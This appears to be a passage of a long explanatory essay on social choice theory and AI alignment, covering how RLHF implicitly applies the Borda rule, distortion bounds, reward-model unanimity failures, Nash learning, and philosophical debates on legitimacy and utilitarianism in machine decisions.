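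One example is a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl," a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it respects a norm that protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up violates that norm but preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available. Leaving it up has two considerations in its favor, and removing it has one. If an option needs at least two, the system may only leave the photograph up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, the system may do neither. These two ways of aggregating values give different results from the same facts. The system may also be unsure who will see the post or how much privacy matters, which calls for uncertainty aggregation.

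Suppose the platform polls its users to avoid all this. Social aggregation, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik write, "cannot replace moral aggregation but merely relocates it—often opaquely." Each user still has to weigh the child's dignity against history, but privately, where nobody can examine the reasoning. The platform must still decide how large a majority is needed to remove a photograph, and whether the woman who was the child in it should have more say than a stranger.

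The voting system for cars built by Noothigattu and colleagues fits this description. It adds up 23 weighted numbers, so the researchers had decided how considerations combine before they learned anyone's weights. The deaths shown in the game were certain to happen, so the system learned nothing about how voters would weigh risks. A player who thought the car should toss a coin had no way to say so.

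Some decisions may not be the group's to make. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik imagine someone who wants their phone to block nude images. Polling other users about what is acceptable would override that person's choice about their own phone. This resembles Sen's example of the scandalous novel. They think there may be reasons to let a doctor or a community's representative block a decision even in shared systems.

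The best reply is that an explicit vote at least makes the relocated choices open to challenge. Feffer and colleagues could calculate how a minority would fare because Noothigattu and colleagues had published their formula. Anyone who objects to a car that takes gender into account can find the weights responsible and demand that the designer make them equal. An engineer's unwritten judgment about how a car should brake is much harder to challenge. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik largely agree. They don't reject social aggregation, and they say that without agreement on moral principles, the best we can hope for is a procedure with explicit assumptions that is open to scrutiny and revision.

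This advantage depends on what the designer publishes and whether anyone can force a change. The average of a million voters' weights doesn't reveal why any of them answered as they did. A resident who finds an unfair weight in a flood controller also needs a way to get it corrected, which the voting formula doesn't provide.

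## Which voting rule is hidden in the training of language models?

The researchers who designed the voting system for cars chose a voting rule and published it. Developers of language models also combine many people's judgments, but they usually treat this as measuring how good an answer is. When people disagree about what makes an answer good, the measurement works as a vote, and the training method determines the voting rule.

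### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

To fit the scores, they normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer x to answer y depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

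P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. An answer whose reward is 1 point higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is 3 points higher wins 95 percent. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable.

The model assigns each answer a single reward for everybody, so it treats disagreement as random error by people who share the same tastes. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) attributes this reward to a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's choices.

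Training a chatbot on its users' feedback can hurt a minority whose needs differ from those of most users. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but low-income students miss information they badly need.

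### Why the reward follows the Borda rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that RLHF in its idealized form ranks answers by the Borda rule. The equation behind the result appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the result. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of the answers to one prompt, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

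1. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted chance of beating each of the others. At the best fit, no small change to r(x) improves the match with the data. This happens only when x's predicted share of wins, averaged over all opponents, equals its actual share.
2. The actual share is x's Borda score.
3. The predicted share is the average of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(z)))) over all answers z, counting x against itself as a tie. This average rises with r(x), and it is the same function of the reward for every answer. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

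Suppose people ask a chatbot whether their town should build a levee, and annotators compare three answers: a firm recommendation, a balanced summary and a muddled summary. Fifty-five percent of the annotators rank them in that order. The other 45 percent put the balanced summary first, the muddled one second and the recommendation last.

| | Against the recommendation | Against the balanced summary | Against the muddled summary | Average |
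|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| **Balanced summary** | 45% | – | 100% | **72.5%** |
| **Muddled summary** | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The balanced summary gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the recommendation to both other answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics of the rule say this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. For a chatbot that discusses local politics with a whole town, it may be reasonable to accept blander answers to avoid taking the majority's side.

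However, the rule doesn't protect everyone who has a lot at stake. It counts how often people prefer an answer, so students who need the Pell Grant have no more influence than if they were mildly curious about it.

As in other Borda votes, annotators can gain by lying. Here, the 55 percent could give the recommendation the highest reward by claiming to prefer the muddled summary to the balanced one.

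### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose three of five people prefer answer X to answer Y by 0.1 units of utility, and the other two prefer Y by 0.9. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, X wins 60 percent of the votes. But Y has the higher average utility, by (2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.3. The votes don't contain enough information for any voting rule to identify the answer with the higher average utility, because the votes would be the same if the two people preferred Y by only 0.1, and X would then have the higher average.

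People's inconsistency turns out to help. Gölz and colleagues give each person their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The parameter β measures how reliably a given difference in utility determines a person's choice. If someone would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6. At that value, the three people who slightly prefer X pick it only 61 percent of the time, while the two who strongly prefer Y pick it 98 percent of the time, so Y wins 63 percent of the comparisons. X wins most comparisons only if β is above about 16, because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how strongly they feel.

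Even with this help, some information is lost. Suppose 18.7 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81.3 percent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. If β is 4.6, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so the votes split evenly between any two answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, but even unlimited votes wouldn't show which answer is special. If there are many answers, a guess will almost always miss the special one and yield less than half its average utility.

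The factor by which the best achievable average utility can exceed what a rule delivers, in the worst case, is the rule's distortion. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They also proved that the distortion of the Borda rule is at most the square of this number.

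| β | Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When β is 4.6, a utility gap of 0.1 raises the chance of picking the better answer from 50 to 61 percent. A gap ten times as large raises it from 50 to 99 percent, an increase less than five times as large. Weak preferences therefore have more influence on the votes than their size justifies.

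Distortion is based on average utility, so it requires comparing utilities between people. The model allows this by assuming the same β for everyone. As in the voting system for cars, this makes a careless annotator appear to have weak preferences, and the votes cannot confirm that β is the same for everyone.

RLHF can do worse than the Borda rule, because developers also limit how far training may move the language model from its original behavior. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which almost all the comparisons involve answer c, which most people like but the model almost never produces. The limit prevents training from moving the model to c, so training can only shift it between a and b. The rewards for a and b depend almost entirely on their rare wins against c. A tiny minority that loves b can give it slightly more of these wins, and training then makes the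 model produce b, even if a is far better for everyone else.

In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the selection of answers to compare is also skewed in certain ways, distortion has no upper limit. These examples work only when the compared answers differ from those the model usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

The leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers, using the same estimation method as RLHF. Its top model could in theory be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The leaderboard also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz and colleagues worry that this uneven sampling could make the ranking less reliable.

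### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

Suppose each district's ranking of the three flood plans is shared by a third of the annotators. Each plan wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so all three get the same reward. Now add C′, a reworded version of plan C, and suppose annotators are evenly split between the two versions.

| | Average share of wins before | Average share of wins after |
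|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 50% | 44% |
| **Plan B** | 50% | **56%** |
| **Plan C** | 50% | 50% |
| **Plan C′** | – | 50% |

B comes first because it usually beats C, and there are now two versions of C. Adding a copy of A instead would have put C first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data can affect the reward even when people's preferences stay the same.

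In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others. If C and C′ each had half the weight of A or B, all the plans would be tied again. The method is robust to near-copies as long as people's preferences change smoothly from one answer to a similar one. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone must still specify when two answers count as similar. Two descriptions of a flood plan might differ by a single word, such as "not," and have opposite meanings.

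Reward models can also fail to respect unanimous preferences. If the model can give each answer any reward, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. But real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they calculate rewards from an answer's features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that the fitted model can give the higher reward to an answer that everyone likes less. This holds for the Bradley–Terry fit and for a broad family of similar methods.

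*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one annotator and a limit on the overall size of the weights. Suppose there are two features, and the annotator gives politeness a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.1.

| | Detail | Politeness | Utility for the annotator | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
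| **Answer 1** | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| **Answer 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Answer 3** | –0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about –0.01 |

The annotator prefers answer 3 to answer 2, but the reward model ranks them the other way around. Two of the three comparisons involve answer 1, which has much more detail than the others, so giving detail almost all the weight fits the data best. Ranking answers 2 and 3 correctly would improve the fit much less, since they differ only slightly. With several annotators, this can happen even if developers don't limit the weights. Disagreement keeps the weights small, because very large weights would produce confident predictions, which fit badly wherever people disagree.

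This failure requires unanimity, which is rare in large groups of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy make it more relevant by treating written principles as the voters, since a few principles will often agree. Some developers have annotators or a model compare answers by a few principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the developers or the public may have written. If the reward model fails when the principles agree, it can give a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

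A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, which allows curves and interactions between features. Unanimity can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their parameters.

Changing the data works better. If the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly, and the two answers in each comparison always differ by the same amount, a simple weighted reward respects unanimity under suitable assumptions. In the example above, the detailed answer would no longer dominate the data. But the reward can still contradict a consistent majority ranking, and developers can't easily collect perfectly even data. More realistically, they can check which kinds of difference are overrepresented in their comparisons.

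Ge and colleagues designed a new rule that always respects unanimity and follows the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the reward model can represent it. But their rule starts from which answer in each pair the majority prefers, so adopting it would change current training methods more than using better data would.

### Better questions and better rules

In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues called for social choice theory to guide alignment. Researchers have since looked for rules and data that avoid the failures above.

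The simplest remedy is to ask each person more than one question. Suppose two answers each get half the votes. People might be indifferent between them, or half might love one and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person chose between the same two answers twice, indifferent people would repeat their choice about half the time, while people who pick their favorite 99 percent of the time would repeat it 98 percent of the time. People may remember their first choice, so it's better if the second question is related but not identical.

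Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. Developers could then maximize average utility or protect the worst-off users. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or measuring how long they take to choose, can provide similar information.

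However, the extra information helps only if the voting rule uses it. Gölz and colleagues proved that their lower bound on distortion still applies to the Borda rule when each person makes many comparisons. The Borda rule pools all the votes regardless of which ones came from the same person, so it loses the information about how strong people's preferences are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the usual comparisons but have the reward model estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's income, affects people's choices. In a test on data where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether an answer avoided harm, the method detected the conflict. Penalizing answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favor harmful answers to "jailbreaks," which are prompts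 designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

Maximal lotteries replace the reward with comparisons between ways of answering. The method looks for probabilities for the possible answers such that people prefer an answer drawn with them to one drawn in any other way at least half the time. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models by training a model against opponents based on its own earlier versions.

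Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee, even when developers limit how far the model may move. Their proof uses a straight-line limit on the Bradley–Terry curve. A person's chance of preferring x to y exceeds one-half by at most

(β / 4) × u(x) − s × u(y)

where s is the amount by which the chance of picking the best possible answer over the worst exceeds one-half. Let x come from Nash learning and y from the policy with the highest average utility. Nash learning wins at least half of these comparisons, so the average of this expression over all users can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most (β / 4) / s times that of Nash learning. If β is 4.6, this is 1.15 / 0.49, or about 2.34.

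The guarantee is about the worst case, so Nash learning doesn't always do better than RLHF. Nash learning picks the recommendation for the levee because 55 percent prefer it to each alternative, and the other 45 percent always get their least favorite answer. It also picks X over Y when everyone chooses consistently, although Y has the higher average utility. Near-copies of an answer can affect the result, though exact copies don't.

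Results can also be good on average but bad for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Their method needs only one comparison per person and achieves the same distortion limit within every group that the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favorite answer that the model is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss.

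They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other people's ratings to measure the results. The groups included people in a particular age range, coffee experts and people who worked from home. In the worst-off group, the method's average distortion was 1.08. Nash learning, which learns a single policy for everyone, had an average distortion of 1.28 in that group, worse than the 1.12 from serving the coffees at random.

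This works for coffee and for many chatbot answers, because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But the three districts must share one flood plan, so a machine that chooses it still has to combine their preferences.

### Measuring a model's impact on people

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Zachary Wojtowicz and colleagues, addresses decisions that everyone has to share. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. It summarizes a machine by its impact, which is how much more or less of each feature the machine's decisions produce on average than coin tosses would.

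Suppose a flood controller saves 10 more homes a year than coin tosses would, but 4 fewer fields. Its impact is (10, –4). A homeowner who values a home at 1 and a field at 0.1 gains 10 × 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 9.6. A farmer with the opposite values gets 10 × 0.1 − 4 × 1 = –3, so the farmer would be better off with coin tosses. The set of all possible impacts is called the impact space. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in the impact, so a designer can search this space for the impact with the highest total welfare while requiring, for example, that nobody does worse than with coin tosses.

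The search handles such a floor by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Harsanyi's theorem supports a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights. Here they follow from the protection the designer wants to guarantee. A designer could also let people lose something in proportion to how much society gains.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that RLHF can have the same average impact as letting a randomly chosen annotator answer each question. This holds if the model faces the same questions in use as in training and chooses between two options with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula, instead of always taking the one with the higher reward. With consistent annotators, such a model would pick X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent. This is slightly worse than a coin toss, because Y has the higher average utility.

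If the annotators are perfectly consistent and each provides the same share of the judgments on every question, the result is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person's preferences decide. Nobody can then gain by lying. The earlier finding that annotators have a reason to lie concerns models that aim for the single highest reward among several answers, so the two results are compatible.

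In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible welfare if a few people care intensely about something that most people weakly oppose. To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices: choices between kidney patients, choices about food donations by 19 participants in the *WeBuildAI* project, comparisons of chatbot answers by 2,387 annotators, and trolley cases from the Moral Machine. The table shows how much of the best achievable welfare a random dictatorship lost, and how often the estimated preferences correctly predicted choices not used to estimate them.

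| | Welfare lost | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Kidney patients** | 15.7% | 88% |
| **Chatbot answers** | 26.0% | 75% |
| **Food donations** | 31.0% | 80% |
| **Trolley cases** | 41.8% | 60% |

The losses were smaller where majorities were larger. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on which features were good but disagreed about how much each one mattered. For chatbot answers and trolley cases, they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad.

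The kidney result is the most reliable. A more flexible model of preferences, which let each feature's effect level off or grow, predicted the kidney choices slightly better, but using the simpler model reduced welfare by only about 1 percent. The trolley result is much weaker, because we can't learn much about what each person wants from a model that predicts 60 percent of choices when guessing would get 50 percent.

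In the chatbot data, some annotators were worse off than with random choices under RLHF, a random dictatorship and even the policy with the highest total welfare. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because it protected a few people with unusual preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that RLHF already distributes harm through the choice of annotators, while an explicit minimum lets people see and dispute how harm is distributed. They don't say who should set the minimum.

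### From the theorems to deployed models

The Borda result applies to a reward model with unlimited data about one prompt. Deployed reward models learn from a small number of comparisons spread over many prompts, and changing the reward for one answer changes it for others. They may roughly follow the Borda rule, but the failure of unanimity shows that we cannot assume they have its guarantees.

Ordinary engineering choices can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects combine several annotators' choices into a majority verdict before they fit the reward. An engineer might do this only to remove noise from the labels, but the training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the levee example, the recommendation wins both of its contests, so it replaces the balanced summary as the answer with the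 highest reward.

The trained model's answers also depend on how strongly developers push it toward high rewards. In the standard method, its chance of giving an answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(k × r), where r is the reward and k is the strength of the push. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 55 percent of annotators prefer the first. If k is 1, the trained model gives the first answer 55 percent of the time. If k is 20, it does so 98 percent of the time.

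The distortion limits describe the worst possible population, and nobody has measured β for the annotators of a deployed model. In the main coffee test, simulated tasters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, yet Nash learning's distortion in the worst-off group was only 1.28. The theorems show which losses are possible given the votes, but measuring the actual losses requires data about the strength of people's preferences.

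To follow Mishra's recommendation that they disclose their voting rule, developers would therefore have to tell outsiders the name of the rule, who the annotators were, which answers they compared, whether their choices were merged into majority verdicts, and how strongly the training pushed the model toward the result.

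## What does a political decision need besides a correct calculation?

If the town published the rule its flood controller uses, South's residents could see how the town arrived at plan B, their worst option, but not why the result should bind them. This question of legitimacy would remain even if the machine's figures were accurate and fully comparable between districts.

### Being right and being in charge

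An accountant may know better than you how to spend your salary, but that doesn't entitle the accountant to spend it. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that whoever knows best has the right to command. An elected council's authority comes from something besides good judgment, and the council keeps it after an occasional mistake.

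John Rawls built a theory of legitimacy around this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who reason carefully and in good faith still end up with different religions, philosophies and ideas of a good life. Rawls calls this reasonable pluralism and expects it to last in any free society.
2. Laws bind everyone, including people who disagree with them, and the state backs them with force.
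3. Free and equal citizens owe one another reasons for using that force, and others must be able to accept those reasons without first converting to a different view of life.
4. So even a true moral doctrine can't justify a society's basic political arrangements by itself, because many reasonable people will reject it.

Utilitarianism is one of these doctrines. Rawls had earlier objected to trading one person's losses for another's gains, but this argument would apply even if such trades were morally right.

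Rawls applied this argument only to constitutions and basic justice. A council can choose a levee by majority vote, and can use a cost-benefit analysis to do so, if the residents have reason to accept the constitution under which it votes. The argument counts against giving a machine authority solely because its total is correct.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, notes the standard reply that nobody can avoid taking a stand on ethical truth, because why reasonable disagreement calls for respect is itself an ethical question. That seems right, so defenders of legitimacy can't claim to be neutral. But they need to defend much less than a utilitarian does. South's residents can agree that the town owes them equal respect without agreeing that it should add up welfare.

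### What would take the place of the sum?

In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy* (2020), Johannes Himmelreich uses the example of a self-driving car turning left. A car that waits for a long gap in the oncoming traffic is safer but holds up everyone behind it. Himmelreich argues that people make this rule together, so it has to respect reasonable pluralism and human agency and come from a legitimate authority. He thinks we shouldn't deduce it from a moral theory about individuals or expect surveys to settle it completely. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* likewise holds that answers to fundamental political questions can't refer to only one moral doctrine.

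Gabriel extends the argument to AI in general. Even if we discovered the true moral theory, perhaps with the help of more advanced AI, we probably couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason alone. Building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who don't accept it and could lead to domination. Weighting several theories by their probability doesn't solve this, because other people will reasonably assign different probabilities. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values could all regard as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

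One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate. One person may support them because they believe life is sacred, and another because human rights reduce suffering. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods such as health care would give a machine more guidance but have less support.

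The second approach is to ask what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that they might require AI to benefit the worst-off most. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) found that participants were more likely to choose a principle that favoured the worst-off when they didn't know their own position.

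The third approach is to have people discuss principles and vote on them. A principle may be justified even though nobody has endorsed it, but a fair vote can also make it binding, which the other two approaches cannot do. Gabriel thinks that less powerful systems may not need this endorsement, but that systems making decisions on a national or international scale may.

In the flood example, a right to life would rule out any plan likely to drown people but wouldn't settle the choice between plans that only damage property. The veil of ignorance is more decisive if we compare the worst-off districts and break ties by the second-worst-off. Each plan gives some district a utility of 0, but the second-worst-off district gets 6 under B, against 3 under A and 4 under C. Summing the utilities also selects B. A majority vote produces a cycle, so the town would first have to agree on a procedure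 for breaking it. Gabriel acknowledges that this could lead to a regress of votes about how to vote.

An agreement can also be wrong. Gabriel warns that past societies accepted serious injustices, and that we may be making similar errors. South may therefore be obliged to obey a legitimate decision and still have good reason to campaign against it.

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two common targets for AI alignment, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They also argue that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. For example, an assistant that screens tenants may help the landlord, but the rejected applicants are owed a justification too. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes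 and can meet a standard of public justification.

That leaves open whether the process has to happen. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a machine approximate the principles people would reach by deliberating fairly. This saves time but brings back some calculation, because the proposal assumes that such an agreement aims at mutual benefit, measured by preferences or welfare. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished reasoning alone from justifying a norm to the people it affects, who can answer back. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses this distinction to separate a "soft" approach, in which a machine anticipates people's objections, from the actual discussion Habermas favored. A machine that correctly predicted South's complaints might choose a better plan, but it would not have given South a say.

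Few public decisions involve everyone they affect, though. A health official can close a restaurant without holding a vote. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, such decisions are acceptable if elected bodies indirectly oversee the officials and the officials can give reasonable justifications that people can use to contest the result. These conditions are more practical than universal agreement, and a town could apply them to a machine.

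### Dignity, groups and family

Other critics think the sum itself leaves something out. In *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz gives four objections based on values that are prominent in sub-Saharan Africa. He thinks any long-standing philosophical tradition probably has something to teach outsiders. He is not arguing that each society's machines should follow local opinion, since majorities can be wrong.

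The first objection concerns dignity. Some African thinkers base dignity on a vital force that comes from God, and others on a person's membership in a community. On either view, a person matters for more than the welfare they experience. Metz imagines a self-driving car carrying two critically injured passengers who will die unless it runs over a pedestrian to reach the hospital in time. Killing one person would save two, but Metz thinks it would violate the pedestrian's right to life.

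The second example concerns groups. Suppose that foreign powers enslave a small people to extract minerals, and that so many others profit that total welfare rises. A weapon that maximized utility would then fight for the oppressors. Metz thinks it should help the oppressed people resist, regardless of the effect on total welfare.

The third concerns family. A household robot that has to save either its owner's mother or a visitor should save the mother, at least by default. A utilitarian robot would save the visitor if that led to a slightly better result.

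The fourth concerns self-sacrifice. If a hungry mother would benefit slightly more than her son from the only portion of food, under utilitarianism she must not give it to him. Similarly, in the flood example, East might offer to accept plan A, its worst option, so that South got 3 instead of 0. The total would fall from 14 to 13, so a machine that only added up utilities would refuse the offer.

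These objections don't all apply equally to government. Metz acknowledges that it would be unjust for officials to favor their own families at the expense of the general welfare, so the objection about family is mainly a reason to program household robots differently. The objections about dignity and groups are more serious for a state, which has the power to kill people or take their land. A utilitarian can reply that real conquests almost never raise total welfare, but Metz objects to making the victims' rights depend on whether they do.

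Metz's *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights* (2024) draws on African philosophy to develop an account of dignity that challenges the usual emphasis on autonomy. Flikschuh's *How not to ground an African moral theory* (2025) argues that Metz relies on the kind of metaphysics he claims to reject. This dispute matters more for Metz's wider theory than for his case against utility maximization, which only requires that people have some kind of dignity.

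### What a measure of preference leaves out

Tasioulas thinks many leading figures in AI treat preference utilitarianism as a default and overlook how contestable it is. Preferences can be prejudiced, misinformed or adapted to oppression, and under this view the preferences of enough bloodthirsty spectators could outweigh a victim's wish to live. He proposes a "humanistic" ethics that includes many values, attention to procedures as well as outcomes, and participation.

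He argues that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery but not be the single best career for them, because several others may be no worse. If public decisions are like this, a machine can rule out bad flood plans but may find no single correct plan among the rest. People who choose among the remaining plans express what kind of town they want, which gives them a reason to make the choice themselves.

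Procedures can matter even when there is one right answer. Most patients want the most accurate cancer diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it, but with a criminal sentence it also matters who decides. Tasioulas thinks that using a robot judge, even a less biased one, would sacrifice a relationship between fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law, because a robot can't share in human solidarity or answer for its decision as a person can. This is plausible for a prison sentence but less so for a routine benefit payment, where most applicants probably care more about getting the right amount quickly.

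Tasioulas also values participation for its own sake. A government could make people content by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but those people would have done nothing to build good lives. Political participation also affirms that citizens are free and equal. Tasioulas mentions a poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favored replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. He sees this as a sign of disillusionment with democracy, but the result is also awkward for his view, since respecting these people's political choices could mean letting them participate less.

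Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences omit people's reasons. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because it helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way to protect people's dignity. A preference model records only the opposite rankings, as if they were matters of taste, although the groups could argue about their reasons and might change their minds. Information also gets lost as it passes between institutions. Someone's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue for the market.

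Edelman and colleagues argue that writing values down as text isn't enough either. An AI system told to be helpful still has to work out whether giving a student the answers to a take-home exam counts as help. They propose "thick models of value," which represent what a value is for, how it relates to other values, and when a change in values is an improvement. In one existing method, people describe in an interview what they attend to when making a difficult choice, then say which values would be wiser in that situation. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent considered the process and its result fair.

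Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are mostly theoretical and have few implementations. The models would also give designers a new kind of power, because someone has to decide what counts as a genuine value in order to filter out slogans and addictions, and the people whose views are filtered out may disagree. Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI representatives could negotiate for citizens when events move too fast for a vote. Better models of people's values might make these representatives more accurate, but citizens would still need a way to appoint, correct and remove them.

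### Power and the individual moral agent

Rainer Mühlhoff (2025) argues in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* that asking how a machine should act is the wrong starting point for AI ethics. Much of AI depends on the collective habits of its users, who provide data and labor, often without noticing. Each person's use may be rational or just fun, while the combined effects harm society. Examining choices one by one will miss those effects.

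Mühlhoff would ask who benefits, who gains power, who is heard, and what business model drives the system. On this view, the main alignment problem concerns the companies that build and deploy AI, and the solution is democratic regulation. In the flood example, Mühlhoff's questions would be who owns the controller, whether the town could switch suppliers, and whether the supplier also sells flood insurance.

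Any public decision about AI should address these questions, but it also needs calculation. A regulator has to measure gains and losses to find out who benefits, and needs statistics to show that one group consistently loses. Work on detecting bias can help the people affected, who need evidence before they can demand regulation, even if it doesn't confront the economic interests involved. Mühlhoff dismisses such work as a free service to industry.

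### Why officials may have reason to be utilitarian

Robert Goodin argues in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995) that utilitarianism is a better guide for public officials than for private persons. The cold, impersonal calculation that critics often complain about is a vice in a friend, but it can be a virtue in an official, who shouldn't favor friends. Officials also make rules for many people they will never meet. They usually know what will happen to most people most of the time, but not how each person will fare, so they have to work with averages and general policies.

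Goodin argues that officials use general rules partly because they lack information about individuals. AI weakens this reason, because a machine that predicts each applicant's needs gives officials that information and lets them treat people case by case. Officials would then need other reasons to stick to public rules, such as people's interest in knowing in advance how the state will treat them.

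In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare separates two levels of moral thought. In everyday life, people should follow fairly simple rules, such as keeping promises and not killing the innocent, because they are biased, hurried and badly informed. When those rules conflict, or when people need to decide which rules to teach, they should think critically and choose whatever serves everyone's preferences best. A being that could do this perfectly, which Hare calls an archangel, would not need everyday rules.

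A utilitarian can use Hare's distinction to answer Metz, arguing that a car should never run over a pedestrian to reach a hospital because permitting such exceptions would lead to fear and abuse. But this reason for strict rules weakens as machines get better at predicting consequences and come closer to Hare's archangel. The remaining reason for them is that people can't easily check whether a machine has become that good, and its owners have an incentive to exaggerate.

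Institutions are the third part of the defense. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* (Bailey, 1997) starts from the kind of coordination problem that Whiff and Poof faced, where the principle of utility alone gives neither agent a definite responsibility. Bailey's solution is to treat institutions as equilibria, meaning patterns of behavior that each person has reason to maintain while others do. People have specific duties within these institutions. If the two districts in the pumping example have an ordinance that sets the new schedule, each knows what to do. People can then use utilitarianism to judge which institutions are best, and Bailey argues that the good ones won't lead to the horrible choices that critics fear.

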